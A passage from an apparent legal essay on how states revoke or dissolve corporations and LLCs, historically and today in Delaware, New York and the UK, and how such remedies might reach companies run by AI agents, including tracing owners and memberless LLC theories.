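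General incorporation laws were not enough to end revocation. More than 90% of states had one by 1875, and the most famous revocation suits came later. The removal of limits on corporate purpose better matches the timing of the decline.

### New Jersey and the competition for charters

New Jersey amended its corporation law in 1888 to let companies own shares in other companies and merge more easily. The Sugar Trust and Standard Oil used these changes to reorganise there, and critics called New Jersey "the traitor state". Noonan reports that 95% of the country's large corporations had New Jersey charters within about a decade, and that filing fees and company taxes supplied 60% of the state's revenue in 1901.

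New Jersey tightened its corporation law in 1913 under political pressure. Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier, more permissive law, took most of the incorporation business and has kept it ever since.

Lamoreaux checked the statutes and found that this competition mostly hadn't weakened other states' laws, though many scholars conclude that it weakened every state's. Fifteen years after New Jersey's amendments, only 13 states had made mergers easier, only six let companies own other companies' shares, and 22 still limited how long a charter could last. States also required out-of-state companies doing business locally to follow local rules, including antitrust laws.

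Her evidence against a general collapse is strong, but a company that wants a more lenient charter needs only one state to offer it. The other states could still exclude the company from their own markets, as Texas did with Waters-Pierce.

The state that issued the charter had little reason to revoke it. Noonan's example is BP's North American subsidiary, a Maryland corporation. An explosion at its Texas refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and BP pipelines in Alaska leaked repeatedly over the next few years. Maryland suffered none of the damage. If it had tried to revoke the charter, Noonan argues, BP would have reincorporated in another state and Maryland would have lost the revenue. Alaska and Texas, which did suffer damage, never tried to revoke the company's permission to do business there either.

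### Fines paid better than forfeiture

Missouri brought more antitrust prosecutions than any other state in Rauch's study, and its record shows how fines began to replace forfeiture. The state's 1889 law gave the prosecutor a fifth of any fine, but only one reported case followed in six years. In 1895 the legislature set fines of $5 to $100 for every day of the violation, gave local prosecutors a quarter of the fine, and let the attorney general recover his expenses if he won. Missouri had brought 13 more cases by 1914.

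The 1895 law also paid a prosecutor between $25 and $500 if the company lost its charter, which was far less than he could earn from a fine. If a company had broken the law for three years, the fine at the top rate would be $109,500, and the local prosecutor would keep $27,375 of it.

Judges, too, preferred fines. In *State v. International Harvester Co. of America*, the Missouri Supreme Court held that it had to order the ouster of an out-of-state company that had broken the antitrust laws, but that it could suspend the order on terms fair to the company and the public. *Antitrust Practice and Procedure In the Formative Era* (May 1987), a study of state enforcement from 1880 to 1918, puts Missouri's fines at $678,000 in five cases by the end of 1915, not counting any that the courts suspended. Judge Walker's opinion in *State v. Amour Packing Co* (1915) still imposed both ouster and a fine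 on each of the meatpackers. But Rauch finds that courts seldom expelled companies completely and usually imposed large fines.

Rauch argues that the main obstacle to state enforcement was prosecutors' lack of money and motive. Kentucky's case against International Harvester lasted five years and took up at least 14 lawyers. States hired private lawyers in 13 of the 71 prosecutions. Nearly all of the most active states paid prosecutors for winning, punished them for not suing (Kansas could jail a county attorney for up to 90 days) or, like New York, had an unusually large attorney general's office. Mississippi was an exception, bringing six cases without offering a special reward, and so was Iowa, which offered a fifth of the fine and brought none. The pattern is still consistent enough to make this a serious explanation. The explanation applies even more strongly to revocation suits, because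 a successful forfeiture did not necessarily bring the state any money.

Regulators gave states another alternative to revoking charters. Oklahoma's 1907 constitution created a commission that could inspect any corporation's books and compel witnesses to appear. Several states also barred unregistered out-of-state companies from enforcing contracts in their courts, which put pressure on a company without ending it. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 and the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. Once officials could order a company to change one practice, revoking its charter seemed a crude way to get the same result.

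### Workers, creditors and local politics

Revoking a large employer's charter could put its workers out of work and leave its suppliers unpaid. Appointing a receiver reduced this problem but did not remove it. The International Harvester court said it could consider the consequences of a penalty before imposing one. Noonan also notes that corporations are taxpayers and employers with lawyers and lobbyists, so attorneys general who take action against one make enemies in their own state.

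Rauch doubts that fear of losing business deterred prosecutors in this period. He argues that local shopkeepers and manufacturers were among the strongest supporters of antitrust law and would have been delighted to see a national competitor leave.

Lamoreaux found that the states most likely to cut back on prosecutions were those where big companies had invested the most in plants they could not move. These were mainly eastern states, where most of the combines had their headquarters. Western farming states, which had strong agrarian movements and less to lose, kept suing for longer. If states had held back for fear that companies would leave, enforcement should instead have been weakest where companies could move most easily. Companies seem to have protected themselves more by becoming important to the places where they stayed than by threatening to leave.

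The evidence suggests that these causes combined. Fines and regulators gave states easier remedies, broad charters removed the simplest ground for forfeiture, and prosecutors had little reason to take on a long case that paid nothing. New Jersey's law mattered most to the largest companies.

### Unocal and other modern petitions

In September 1998 Robert Benson, a law professor in Los Angeles, and a coalition of activist groups petitioned California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to seek the dissolution of the Union Oil Company of California (Unocal). They accused the company of repeated environmental and workplace violations, including its part in the 1969 Santa Barbara oil spill, and of complicity in forced labour on a gas pipeline in Burma. Lungren's office refused within days. The petitioners tried again with his successor, Bill Lockyer, who also refused.

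The decision to sue for dissolution belonged to the attorney general, who did not sue, so no court considered whether the accusations against Unocal justified dissolving it. Burmese villagers separately sued the company for damages, and it settled with them in 2005.

An attorney general can still end a corporation. In 1998, New York's Dennis Vacco sued to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, two non-profit corporations that he accused of spreading misleading science for the cigarette companies. The industry's settlement with the states that November required both to close. The cigarette companies that had funded them kept their own charters and agreed to pay the states billions of dollars. Missouri's prosecutors had been making roughly the same trade a century earlier, letting companies keep their charters in return for payment.

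The campaign group Free Speech For People (2015) has drafted a model law that would let citizens and shareholders sue for revocation without relying on the attorney general. They would have to allege that the company had committed three different felonies in ten years. The court procedure would stay the same. The proposal addresses what went wrong in the Unocal case, but it is poorly suited to a company that an AI agent has recently set up, which may do serious damage before anyone can allege three felonies.

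### Arthur Andersen and the argument over deterrence

Arthur Andersen, the firm people usually mention when they warn against corporate death sentences, never lost a charter. It was an accounting partnership with about 85,000 employees worldwide. In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. A jury convicted the firm in June. Federal rules bar convicted felons from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August, and most of its staff had to find other jobs. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

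Prosecutors became more cautious about charging large companies. They increasingly used deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company pays a penalty and promises reforms, and the government drops the charges if the company complies.

In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff tested the fear that a criminal conviction will destroy a company. He found no publicly traded company convicted of a federal crime between 2001 and 2010 that had failed because of its conviction. Andersen was unusual because an auditor depends on its reputation and can't work without a licence. Its clients had also started to leave before the verdict.

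Markoff's result suggests that convictions rarely destroy companies, but his sample may contain mostly companies that were likely to survive. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and after 2002 they had reason to offer agreements to the companies that a conviction might have destroyed. His result also can't settle the argument about charters, because a convicted company normally keeps its charter and continues trading.

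Noonan uses BP's record to argue for charter revocation as a deterrent. The company paid a $50 million criminal fine over the Texas refinery explosion, $20 million over an Alaskan oil spill and more than $300 million for manipulating the propane market. Then in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 workers. Noonan concludes that BP treated fines as a cost of doing business, and that only a threat to the company's existence would have changed its behaviour. He wants Congress to let federal courts revoke a company's state charter after repeated convictions for serious crimes, while protecting employees and barring the guilty executives from rebuilding the company.

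Large fines failed to prevent another disaster at BP. We can only guess whether the threat of revocation would have done better, because no state has revoked the charter of a company that size in living memory. To protect the employees, somebody would have to buy the refineries and keep them running, so the loss would fall mainly on BP's shareholders, much as a very large fine would. His proposed ban on executives is more distinctive, and it addresses the weakness that let the Sugar Trust's managers start again in New Jersey.

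Federal courts already have a similar power over companies that exist mainly to commit crimes. Under the sentencing guidelines, a judge can fine such a company enough to take everything it owns.

### A company with no employees

The concern for workers disappears if a company is only an AI agent with a bank account. Customers who have paid in advance and suppliers who haven't been paid could still lose money, but a receiver can handle their claims as usual. Local politicians would also have less reason to protect the company. The eastern states in Lamoreaux's account were lenient with companies that mattered to their economies, but few legislators would defend a single LLC that sells logos and has no payroll or factory.

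States still compete for charters, and a state that earns fees from thousands of small LLCs has a reason to keep its rules attractive, even if it doesn't depend on the fee from any one of them. The harm will often happen outside the chartering state, as it did with BP and Maryland. Broad corporate purposes are just as much of an obstacle. Because an LLC can usually do any lawful business, the state would have to prove fraud or some other serious abuse. Showing that an agent formed to sell logos had started trading crypto would not be enough.

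Fines are a much weaker substitute for dissolution against an AI agent's LLC than they were against the meatpackers in Missouri, who had money and wanted to keep selling meat in the state. An LLC with $300 can't pay a large fine, and its agent may not respond to one at all, so dissolution becomes more useful in these cases. But a busy prosecutor can collect little from a poor defendant, which was one reason states stopped bringing these suits.

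The threat of dissolution may lead an owner to supervise the agent more carefully if she has money in the LLC or wants to run another one. If she has already walked away, the threat deters nobody, and the only reason left to dissolve the company is to stop it from trading.

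## Dissolving a company today

An official who wants to end a company can sue to have a court dissolve it, or let the registry remove it for missing a tax payment or an annual filing. In a suit, the court can put a receiver in charge of the company's property, but the official has to prove serious wrongdoing. The registry needs almost no proof, but the owner can usually undo the removal, and a Delaware LLC can go three years without paying its tax before it loses its legal existence.

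### Suing in Delaware

Because so many companies form in Delaware, its attorney general often has the power to sue. The Delaware Code's *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure* lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's business disputes, to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. This type of suit descends from quo warranto. The state can't sue over nonuse during the corporation's first two years.

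A separate Delaware Code provision for LLCs, *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings* (2026), lets the court cancel an LLC's certificate of formation, the filed document that creates it, if the LLC abuses or misuses its "powers, privileges or existence". The provision does not mention non-use, so the court cannot use it to cancel an LLC merely for being idle. For both corporations and LLCs, the Delaware Code allows the court to appoint a receiver to wind the company up.

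Neither provision defines abuse. Open Casebook describes revocation as a remedy for crimes that are "severe and continual". By that standard, one unlawful contract signed by an AI agent would probably not justify revocation, nor would the mere fact that software runs the company.

Backpage, the advertising site mentioned earlier, is the usual example for LLCs. In November 2018 the court wrote that Backpage's companies must be "forever denied the rights and privileges" of Delaware LLCs (quoted in Open Casebook). *Delaware A.G. Obtains Cancellation of LLC Certificate of Formation* (Pileggi, 2019) reports that the attorney general then obtained a consent judgment, dated 11 June 2019, to cancel several LLCs connected with the site. The site was already offline, so the cancellation mainly updated the register.

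### Suing in New York

Section 1101 of New York's Business Corporation Law (New York State Senate, *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution*) lets the attorney general sue to dissolve a corporation that obtained its charter by fraud, exceeded its legal authority or did business "in a persistently fraudulent or illegal manner". Either side can demand a jury trial.

The state may not need a trial to dissolve a company that doesn't seriously dispute the facts. In 1994 a New York appeal court dissolved Oliver Schools, which ran four business schools, on written evidence alone. The company argued that only a jury could decide whether its misconduct deserved dissolution, but the court rejected that argument in its opinion, published by Counsel Stack. LexPlug's case summary, *People v. Oliver Schools, Inc*, gives the test for dissolution as a grave, substantial and continuing abuse that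 harms or threatens the public.

Section 1101 has two large gaps for anyone pursuing an AI agent. It covers only corporations, while agents' companies are usually LLCs, and it applies only to companies formed in New York. The Commercial Division Blog's *New York Courts Cannot Dissolve Business Entities Formed Under Another State's Laws* (2016) reports an appeal court ruling that a New York judge could not dissolve an LLC formed in another state, even though it operated in New York. The attorney general can ask a court to cancel an out-of-state corporation's authority to do business in New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Business Corporation Law Section 1303*. Texas cancelled Waters-Pierce's authority to do business there in 1900, with the results described earlier.

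Three recent New York cases show what judges look for before they dissolve a company.

### Northern Leasing

Northern Leasing Systems leased credit card machines to small businesses. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Matter of People v Northern Leasing Sys., Inc* (Webber, 2021), outside sales agents misled owners about what they were signing. The leases typically ran for 48 months and could not be cancelled, although the machine was usually worth only a few hundred dollars. When customers stopped paying, the company and its affiliates sued them in New York City, though more than 95% of them lived elsewhere. The group filed over 30,000 of these suits from 2010 onwards and won more than 19,000 by default.

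The attorney general filed the state's second case against the group in April 2016, with sworn statements from 873 customers. The first had ended in 2013 with an order forbidding further deceptive practices.

In May 2020 a trial judge dissolved Northern Leasing Systems and barred an affiliate, Lease Finance Group, from the equipment leasing business, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter of Amici Curiae, Handoush v. Lease Fin. Group, LLC* (2020). An appeal court upheld the decision in February 2021. The state had asked to dissolve only Northern Leasing, the one corporation it sued. It sought injunctions against the other five companies, which were all LLCs.

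Parts of the ruling would help a state against an AI agent's company. New York's general anti-fraud statute, Executive Law § 63(12), doesn't require proof that anyone meant to deceive. Under Webber, the test is only whether the conduct had "the capacity or tendency to deceive", so a court wouldn't have to decide what a piece of software intended. Northern Leasing blamed its outside sales agents, but the judges answered that it had ignored hundreds of complaints about them. An AI agent's owner who ignored similar complaints would have trouble with the same defence. The judges also held the chief executive and a vice president personally liable because they had taken part in the fraud or known about it.

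The scheme outlasted the company. In November 2021 an appeal court found that the respondents in another case had carried on the same "massive fraudulent scheme" with materially identical lease terms, according to the opinion on Leagle. A decision published by the New York Courts shows that the attorney general also had to sue again to stop people from collecting on leases that the 2020 order had already rescinded, and that a judge granted the request.

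### The National Rifle Association and the Trump companies

New York's provision for dissolving non-profits closely follows the one for businesses. In August 2020, Attorney General Letitia James sued under the non-profit provision to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group organized as a New York non-profit, accusing its leaders of spending the group's money on themselves.

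Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the claims for dissolution in March 2022. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the NRA, its members and its donors, and that the state had not described the kind of public harm that would justify ending the organisation. Less drastic remedies were available, and dissolution would have affected the members' rights to speak and associate. The rest of the case went ahead, and in February 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had led the group for decades, had cost it $5.4 million. Cohen later banned him from paid work there for ten years.

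James sued Donald Trump and his companies in September 2022 for exaggerating the value of their properties to lenders and insurers. A year later, before the trial began, Justice Arthur Engoron found them liable for fraud, cancelled their New York business certificates and told the parties to suggest receivers who could dissolve the companies.

It was unclear what this order would do, because the statute Engoron relied on deals with certificates that register a trading name, and cancelling one does not end the company that uses the name. An appeal court suspended this part of the order within two weeks. In February 2024 Engoron withdrew it, having decided that a court-appointed monitor and a compliance director could supervise the companies. He also imposed a penalty of about $355 million on Trump and barred him from running a New York company for three years. In August 2025 the appeal court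 threw out the penalty, which had grown to about half a billion dollars with interest, but left the other restrictions in place. Both sides appealed to the state's highest court.

Whether a court dissolved the company seems to have depended on who was harmed. Northern Leasing had cheated thousands of small businesses and broken an earlier order. The NRA's alleged victims were its own supporters, and the Trump companies had misled large banks that got their money back. A company whose AI agent defrauds hundreds of customers would resemble Northern Leasing. If the agent instead wastes its own company's money, the case would be closer to the NRA's, and the state would probably fail to get the company dissolved.

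A judge might also put an AI agent's company under supervision instead of dissolving it, as happened with the Trump companies. That could mean letting the LLC keep trading as long as a human approves each payment, which is already Meow's default setting. This would work only if someone were willing to approve the payments.

### Losing an LLC over $400

Delaware can end an LLC for failing to pay its annual tax, without proving any other wrongdoing. The Delaware Code's *Construction and application of chapter and limited liability company agreement* sets the tax at $400 for each calendar year, due on 1 June of the following year. The state sends a bill to the LLC's registered agent at least 60 days before the due date. An LLC that misses the deadline owes a $200 penalty and interest of 1.5% a month, and loses its "good standing".

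Losing good standing has little effect on an LLC. The LLC can't bring a lawsuit in Delaware, make most filings with the state, or get the certificate that some banks and business partners ask for. But it still exists, its contracts are valid, and it can defend itself in court. Its members don't become liable for its debts just because it hasn't paid the tax. An AI agent could keep selling logos through the LLC for three years.

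The state automatically cancels the certificate of formation three years after the missed deadline, without a lawsuit or a judge.

The attorney general can act much sooner. Once the tax is three months overdue, she can ask the Court of Chancery, on five days' notice to the LLC, for an injunction barring it from doing any business "within the State of Delaware or elsewhere". She only has to prove that the LLC hasn't paid. For corporations, the Delaware Code's *Further remedy in Court of Chancery; appointment of receiver or trustee* (2012) lets the attorney general seek a receiver after a year of unpaid franchise tax.

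An injunction for unpaid tax is probably the easiest court order to get against a neglected AI agent's LLC, but the LLC can end it by paying what it owes and the court costs. People also give AI agents jobs like paying a $400 bill on time, so the tax route works best against an LLC whose owner has lost interest and whose agent has no instructions to pay or has run out of money.

An LLC can also lose its certificate if its registered agent resigns and the LLC doesn't appoint another within 30 days. This is far quicker than waiting for a tax default, but it depends on a private firm deciding to drop a customer.

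An owner can revive an LLC after either kind of cancellation by filing a certificate and paying a $180 fee plus the tax, penalties and interest due. An owner who missed three years of tax would owe $1,200 in tax and $600 in penalties, plus interest. The Delaware Code sets no deadline for revival. The Code doesn't provide for reviving an LLC that a court has cancelled for abuse, so the owner would have to get the judgment reversed.

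### Winding up and strike-off in the UK

The UK also has separate procedures for wrongdoing and neglect. The Insolvency Service, a government agency, investigates companies that are still trading. If it finds serious misconduct, the government can petition the High Court to wind the company up "in the public interest", and the judge must decide whether that would be just and equitable. The company receives the petition and can contest it. In an urgent case, the court can put a provisional liquidator in charge before the hearing.

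The Insolvency Service (2026) had about 67 of these investigations open at the end of an average month in 2025–26, and concluded 185 over the year. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that a typical investigation takes about four and a half months, not counting the court case.

Compulsory strike-off is the routine procedure. Companies House, which runs the register, can start it if a company appears to have stopped trading, for example because it hasn't filed its accounts. The registrar writes to the company twice and publishes a notice in The Gazette, the official journal. If nobody objects, the registrar can strike the company off two months later. Dissolution usually follows within about a week, according to Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026).

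Companies House can also start the process when a company has no directors. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, so if the only director of an AI agent's company resigned and nobody replaced her, Companies House could remove the company even if the agent kept it operating. Delaware has no such rule for LLCs.

Late filings and objections can interrupt a strike-off. The Gazette lists three strike-off actions by Companies House against one company. Companies House dropped the first in December 2022, suspended the second in August 2024 and dropped it that October, then suspended the third in April 2025 and dropped it six months later. Creditors have good reason to object because once a company has been struck off, everything it owns passes to the Crown, including the cash in its bank account, as the law firm Talbots Law warns. A former director or shareholder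 can usually apply to restore the company within six years, and creditors can ask a court to do so.

Since 2024 the registrar has also been able to use a faster strike-off procedure against companies that registered on a false basis. Companies House began this procedure against 920 companies in 2025–26, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). It can be used against an agent's company that a fraudster set up in a stranger's name, but not against one that gave accurate details and misbehaved later.

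### How rare dissolution for wrongdoing is

British figures make the comparison easiest, because the same government publishes both counts.

| UK measure | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies dissolved, by any route | April 2025 to March 2026 | 787,261 |
| Companies put on the path to expedited strike-off | April 2025 to March 2026 | 920 |
| Companies wound up in the public interest | April 2025 to March 2026 | 52 |
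| Voluntary dissolutions | April to June 2026 | 80,643 |
| Compulsory strike-offs | April to June 2026 | 67,815 |
| Dissolutions after liquidation | April to June 2026 | 8,057 |
| Companies restored to the register | April to June 2026 | 1,642 |

In 2025–26, about 15,000 other companies were dissolved for every one that a court wound up in the public interest. Many of their owners had asked for dissolution, so compulsory strike-offs are a fairer comparison. If these made up 43% of all dissolutions, as they did in the following quarter, there were about 340,000 of them, or 6,500 for every public-interest case.

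The count of 52 leaves out some action against wrongdoing, because officials also strike companies off to tackle it. Mondaq cites a National Crime Agency figure of 11,500 companies struck off in one year for breaking registered-office rules, as part of a project targeting companies suspected of enabling crime. Even if all of those were fraudulent, routine removals would still far outnumber removals for misconduct.

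Companies House referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service in 2025–26, which led to 14 completed investigations and five winding-up orders during the year. The High Court wound up three connected companies that had registered more than 11,000 others without proper checks. Officials had to deal with those other companies separately, because winding up the three did not remove them.

Restoration is uncommon. Between April and June 2026, Companies House restored roughly one company for every 95 it struck off, although most of the restored companies had probably left the register earlier. Most owners seem content to leave their companies dissolved. An owner whose agent is still earning money would have more reason to seek restoration.

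Delaware's figures are harder to find. The state must publish the names of the LLCs it cancels for unpaid tax, but the Delaware Code requires it to keep the list online for only one week a year. Suits like the one against Backpage are so rare that lawyers cite them individually.

### One LLC on two timetables

Suppose that the logo-selling LLC described earlier formed in Delaware on 4 January 2027 and has never paid its annual tax. Its first payment is due on 1 June 2028, 514 days after it formed. The table counts the tax route from that due date and the suit from the day the attorney general files it. It assumes that the LLC doesn't answer the suit. The court's rules set the 20 days to answer, but the dates for delivery and judgment are guesses.

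| Route and day | What happens | What the LLC may lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Suit, day 0 | The attorney general files her complaint | Trade as usual, unless the judge issues a temporary order |
| Suit, day 10 | The registered agent receives the papers | Trade as usual and prepare a defence |
| Suit, day 30 | The deadline to answer passes | Trade as usual and ask to answer late |
| Suit, day 90 | The judge cancels the certificate and appoints a receiver | Nothing by itself; the receiver collects its money, pays its debts and distributes the rest |
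| Tax, day 0 | The LLC misses the 1 June 2028 deadline | Trade and sign contracts, but not sue in Delaware |
| Tax, day 30 | The state may sue for the unpaid tax | The same |
| Tax, day 97 | A judge may stop the LLC from trading, if the attorney general asked on day 92 | No business anywhere until it pays, if the judge grants the order |
| Tax, day 1,095 | The state cancels the certificate on 1 June 2031 | No new business, though the owner can revive it |

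If the attorney general never asks for an injunction, the LLC can trade for 1,609 days, or nearly four and a half years, from its formation to its cancellation. A suit would be much faster if nobody defended it, but a company with good lawyers can make it take just as long. In the Northern Leasing case, about 1,500 days passed between the state's petition and the dissolution order, and the company's appeal took another 258.

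The attorney general could combine the two routes by using the tax default to get an injunction while she gathers evidence of fraud. But day 90 is an optimistic estimate for the suit even if nobody defends it, because her staff would first have to find enough victims to prove abuse.

### If the software keeps trading

If an agent keeps taking orders after its company's dissolution, what happens to those contracts depends mainly on how the company ended.

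A dissolved Delaware corporation survives for at least three years so that it can sue, be sued, sell its property and pay its debts, "but not for the purpose of continuing the business", as the Delaware Code puts it. If customers had paid for logos before dissolution, the company's agent could still deliver them or refund the money, but it could not lawfully take new orders. A customer who placed a new order anyway could still sue the company, and any creditor could ask the court to appoint a receiver. Shareholders who dissolved the corporation voluntarily can also revoke the dissolution within three years, under the Delaware Code's *Revocation of voluntary dissolution; restoration of expired certificate of incorporation*.

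Under the Delaware Code, an LLC normally dissolves, settles its affairs and then cancels its certificate of formation. Cancellation for unpaid tax reverses that order, so an LLC that has lost its certificate may still have money, debts and customers.

Suppose an agent takes $4,000 in orders in the three months after the state cancels its LLC for unpaid tax. If the owner then revives the LLC, the law treats the certificate as if it had never lapsed. The contracts become valid, the $4,000 belongs to the LLC, and the LLC alone is liable for the work, even though it did not legally exist when the agent acted. The rule protects customers who had no reason to look up the LLC's tax record. It also lets an owner wait to see whether the agent makes money before deciding whether to pay the state.

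If nobody revives the LLC, the customers' position is much less certain. A person who knowingly makes a contract for a company that doesn't exist can be personally bound by it, so a court might hold the owner personally liable for the orders if she knew about the cancellation and left the agent running. If she had forgotten about the agent, the customers might have nobody to collect a refund from, even though they would have a strong moral claim to one.

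After a court-ordered cancellation, the receiver would have to decide which of the later customers to refund. The receiver could pay them from the bank account, but would need the key to pay them from a wallet.

States can also sue people who keep trading through a dissolved company. *Actions or Special Proceedings by Attorney-General* (New York Laws, 2017) allows the attorney general to sue to stop "any person or persons" from acting as a corporation without being one. A court could apply this provision to an owner who left her agent running after dissolution, but the attorney general would first have to find her.

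## Finding the company and a person who can be ordered to act

A court can only give orders to a person or a legal entity. Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot* that nobody can sue a robot because the law treats it as property. The same is true of an AI agent. An official who wants to stop one must identify the company it acts through and then, in most cases, the human who controls that company.

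A court can dissolve an LLC, or order its bank to hand over money, without knowing who owns the LLC. But an LLC can't be jailed for contempt, and it can't enter a wallet's key unless a person or software does it on the LLC's behalf. An injunction usually also binds a company's officers, employees and active helpers if they have notice of it, so each human the official identifies makes the order more useful.

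### From a sale to a company

Suppose a customer complains that the logo-selling agent took $200 and delivered nothing. The invoice may name the LLC. If it shows only a brand name, an attorney general can subpoena the firm that processed the card payment, which can identify whose account received the money. She can then look up the LLC in the state's register.

She learns less from a crypto payment. The customer can show her the wallet address, and the blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, shows where the money went next, but neither gives a name. She may still get one if the money passed through an exchange that checked its customers' identities, or if whoever rents out the agent's server has billing details. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property law has always relied on tracing things to an owner, and that software able to copy itself and earn its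 own money makes this harder.

Once she has the LLC's name, she can easily serve it by formally delivering the court papers to its registered agent. If that firm has resigned or can't be found, Delaware lets her serve the Secretary of State instead. The case can go ahead even if no human at the LLC reads the papers.

### From the company to its owner

Delaware's public record of an LLC gives its name and registered agent but doesn't have to name an owner. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) points out that most states can't tell the police who is behind an anonymous company because they never collected the information. Delaware requires an LLC to give its registered agent the name, address and telephone number of a human contact, but the contact can be an employee with no stake in the business. The IRS has the name of a responsible party, but federal law keeps tax information confidential,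 and a state fraud case would not normally qualify for an exception.

Congress tried to fill this gap in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act. It required most small companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues) puts the number of companies originally covered at about 32 million. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which left about 20,000 foreign companies still covered. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

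A Delaware LLC formed for an AI agent has nothing to report to FinCEN. A foreign company that registers to do business in an American state must report its foreign owners, but not its American ones. FinCEN announced that it would delete what American owners had already filed.

On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting records. The Act itself is still in force, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it. If the states win, American companies may have to report again.

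Oregon's attorney general, who leads the coalition, argues in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) that the exemption makes it harder for state investigators to trace money. He is surely right, although the database had given those investigators little help so far. Even federal agencies had limited access to it, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*. A dishonest owner could also always file a false name.

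The bank's file is now the best source for finding out who is behind a company. A federal rule requires banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company customer, and one person who controls it. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN accepts that it must now revise this rule, though the exemption didn't change it. An attorney general who subpoenaed the records of an identity check like the one Crawford went through would learn whom to approach. An LLC that keeps all its money in a self-custodied wallet has no such file. The A-corp proposal for AI-run companies would address this gap with its own identity requirements.

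### What Britain and the EU require

Britain keeps the same kind of information in a free public register. Since 2016 most companies have had to name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, or who controls them in some other way. Since November 2025 new directors and controllers have also had to verify their identity, and existing directors had a year to do the same. An investigator can look up a British company in a few minutes and find at least one human director, whom a court can order to act.

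EU countries keep ownership registers too, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened them to everyone. Authorities and banks can still use them, as can journalists and others who show a legitimate interest. The ruling protects owners' privacy but makes it harder for victims to investigate for themselves. It makes little difference to a prosecutor.

These registers can contain false information, and a listed controller may be a victim of identity theft. They still give an official a better starting point than Delaware's, because a missing or false name is itself a breach she can act on.

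### An LLC with no members

Ownership records assume that somebody owns the company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that an American LLC can do without an owner. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the construction in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
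3. She transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. She leaves the LLC, which then has no members.

The software still has no legal rights, but nobody inside the LLC can overrule it.

The obvious obstacle is a rule in the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute, that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. In a 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs, Bayern writes that the act is the basis for LLC law in more than twenty states. He argues that the 90 days are only a default, which the operating agreement can lengthen or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days, or another period set in the agreement.

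Bayern also offers two fallback methods in case a court insists that an LLC have members. The founder can form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the LLC can have human members with no practical power. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, where 990 must agree to any change and 20 have been paid in advance to vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so the software's instructions would never change.

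Other countries leave less room for this. Bayern, Burri and colleagues found in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that most German scholars accept a memberless company only as a temporary stage before dissolution. Swiss foundations never have members, but they need human trustees and answer to a government supervisor. Britain requires an ordinary company to have a human director, which rules out that form. A limited liability partnership, which needs no directors, might survive for a while if all its members left at once, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and it could not file valid accounts.

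### Scherer's objections

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, thinks American courts would reject this arrangement. According to Bayern's account of *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018), his argument relies partly on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer thinks a company without members stops being an LLC. Many statutes also provide for management by members or managers, and software is neither. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, gives this point some support. It finds that a manager of a non-corporate firm may be a company but must still be a legal person.

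Scherer objects more broadly that the result is absurd, because the law exists to order human affairs and legislators who wrote flexible rules for small businesses didn't intend to let software own property. LoPucki, who takes the danger from AI-run companies very seriously, also doubts that the memberless LLC works, but he accepts the version with two LLCs.

Bayern replies that a definition can't override a section that directly addresses the same situation. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the section on dissolution expressly allows an LLC to exist for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one after the last member leaves. The model act also permits "shelf" LLCs, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one.

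Bayern answers the charge of absurdity by asking what a court would do. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that the robot lives there. The seller has been paid and nobody has lost anything, so it's hard to see what the neighbours could sue for or who should get the house. Bayern adds that his method needs to work in only one state, because other states normally apply to a company's internal affairs the law of the state where it was formed.

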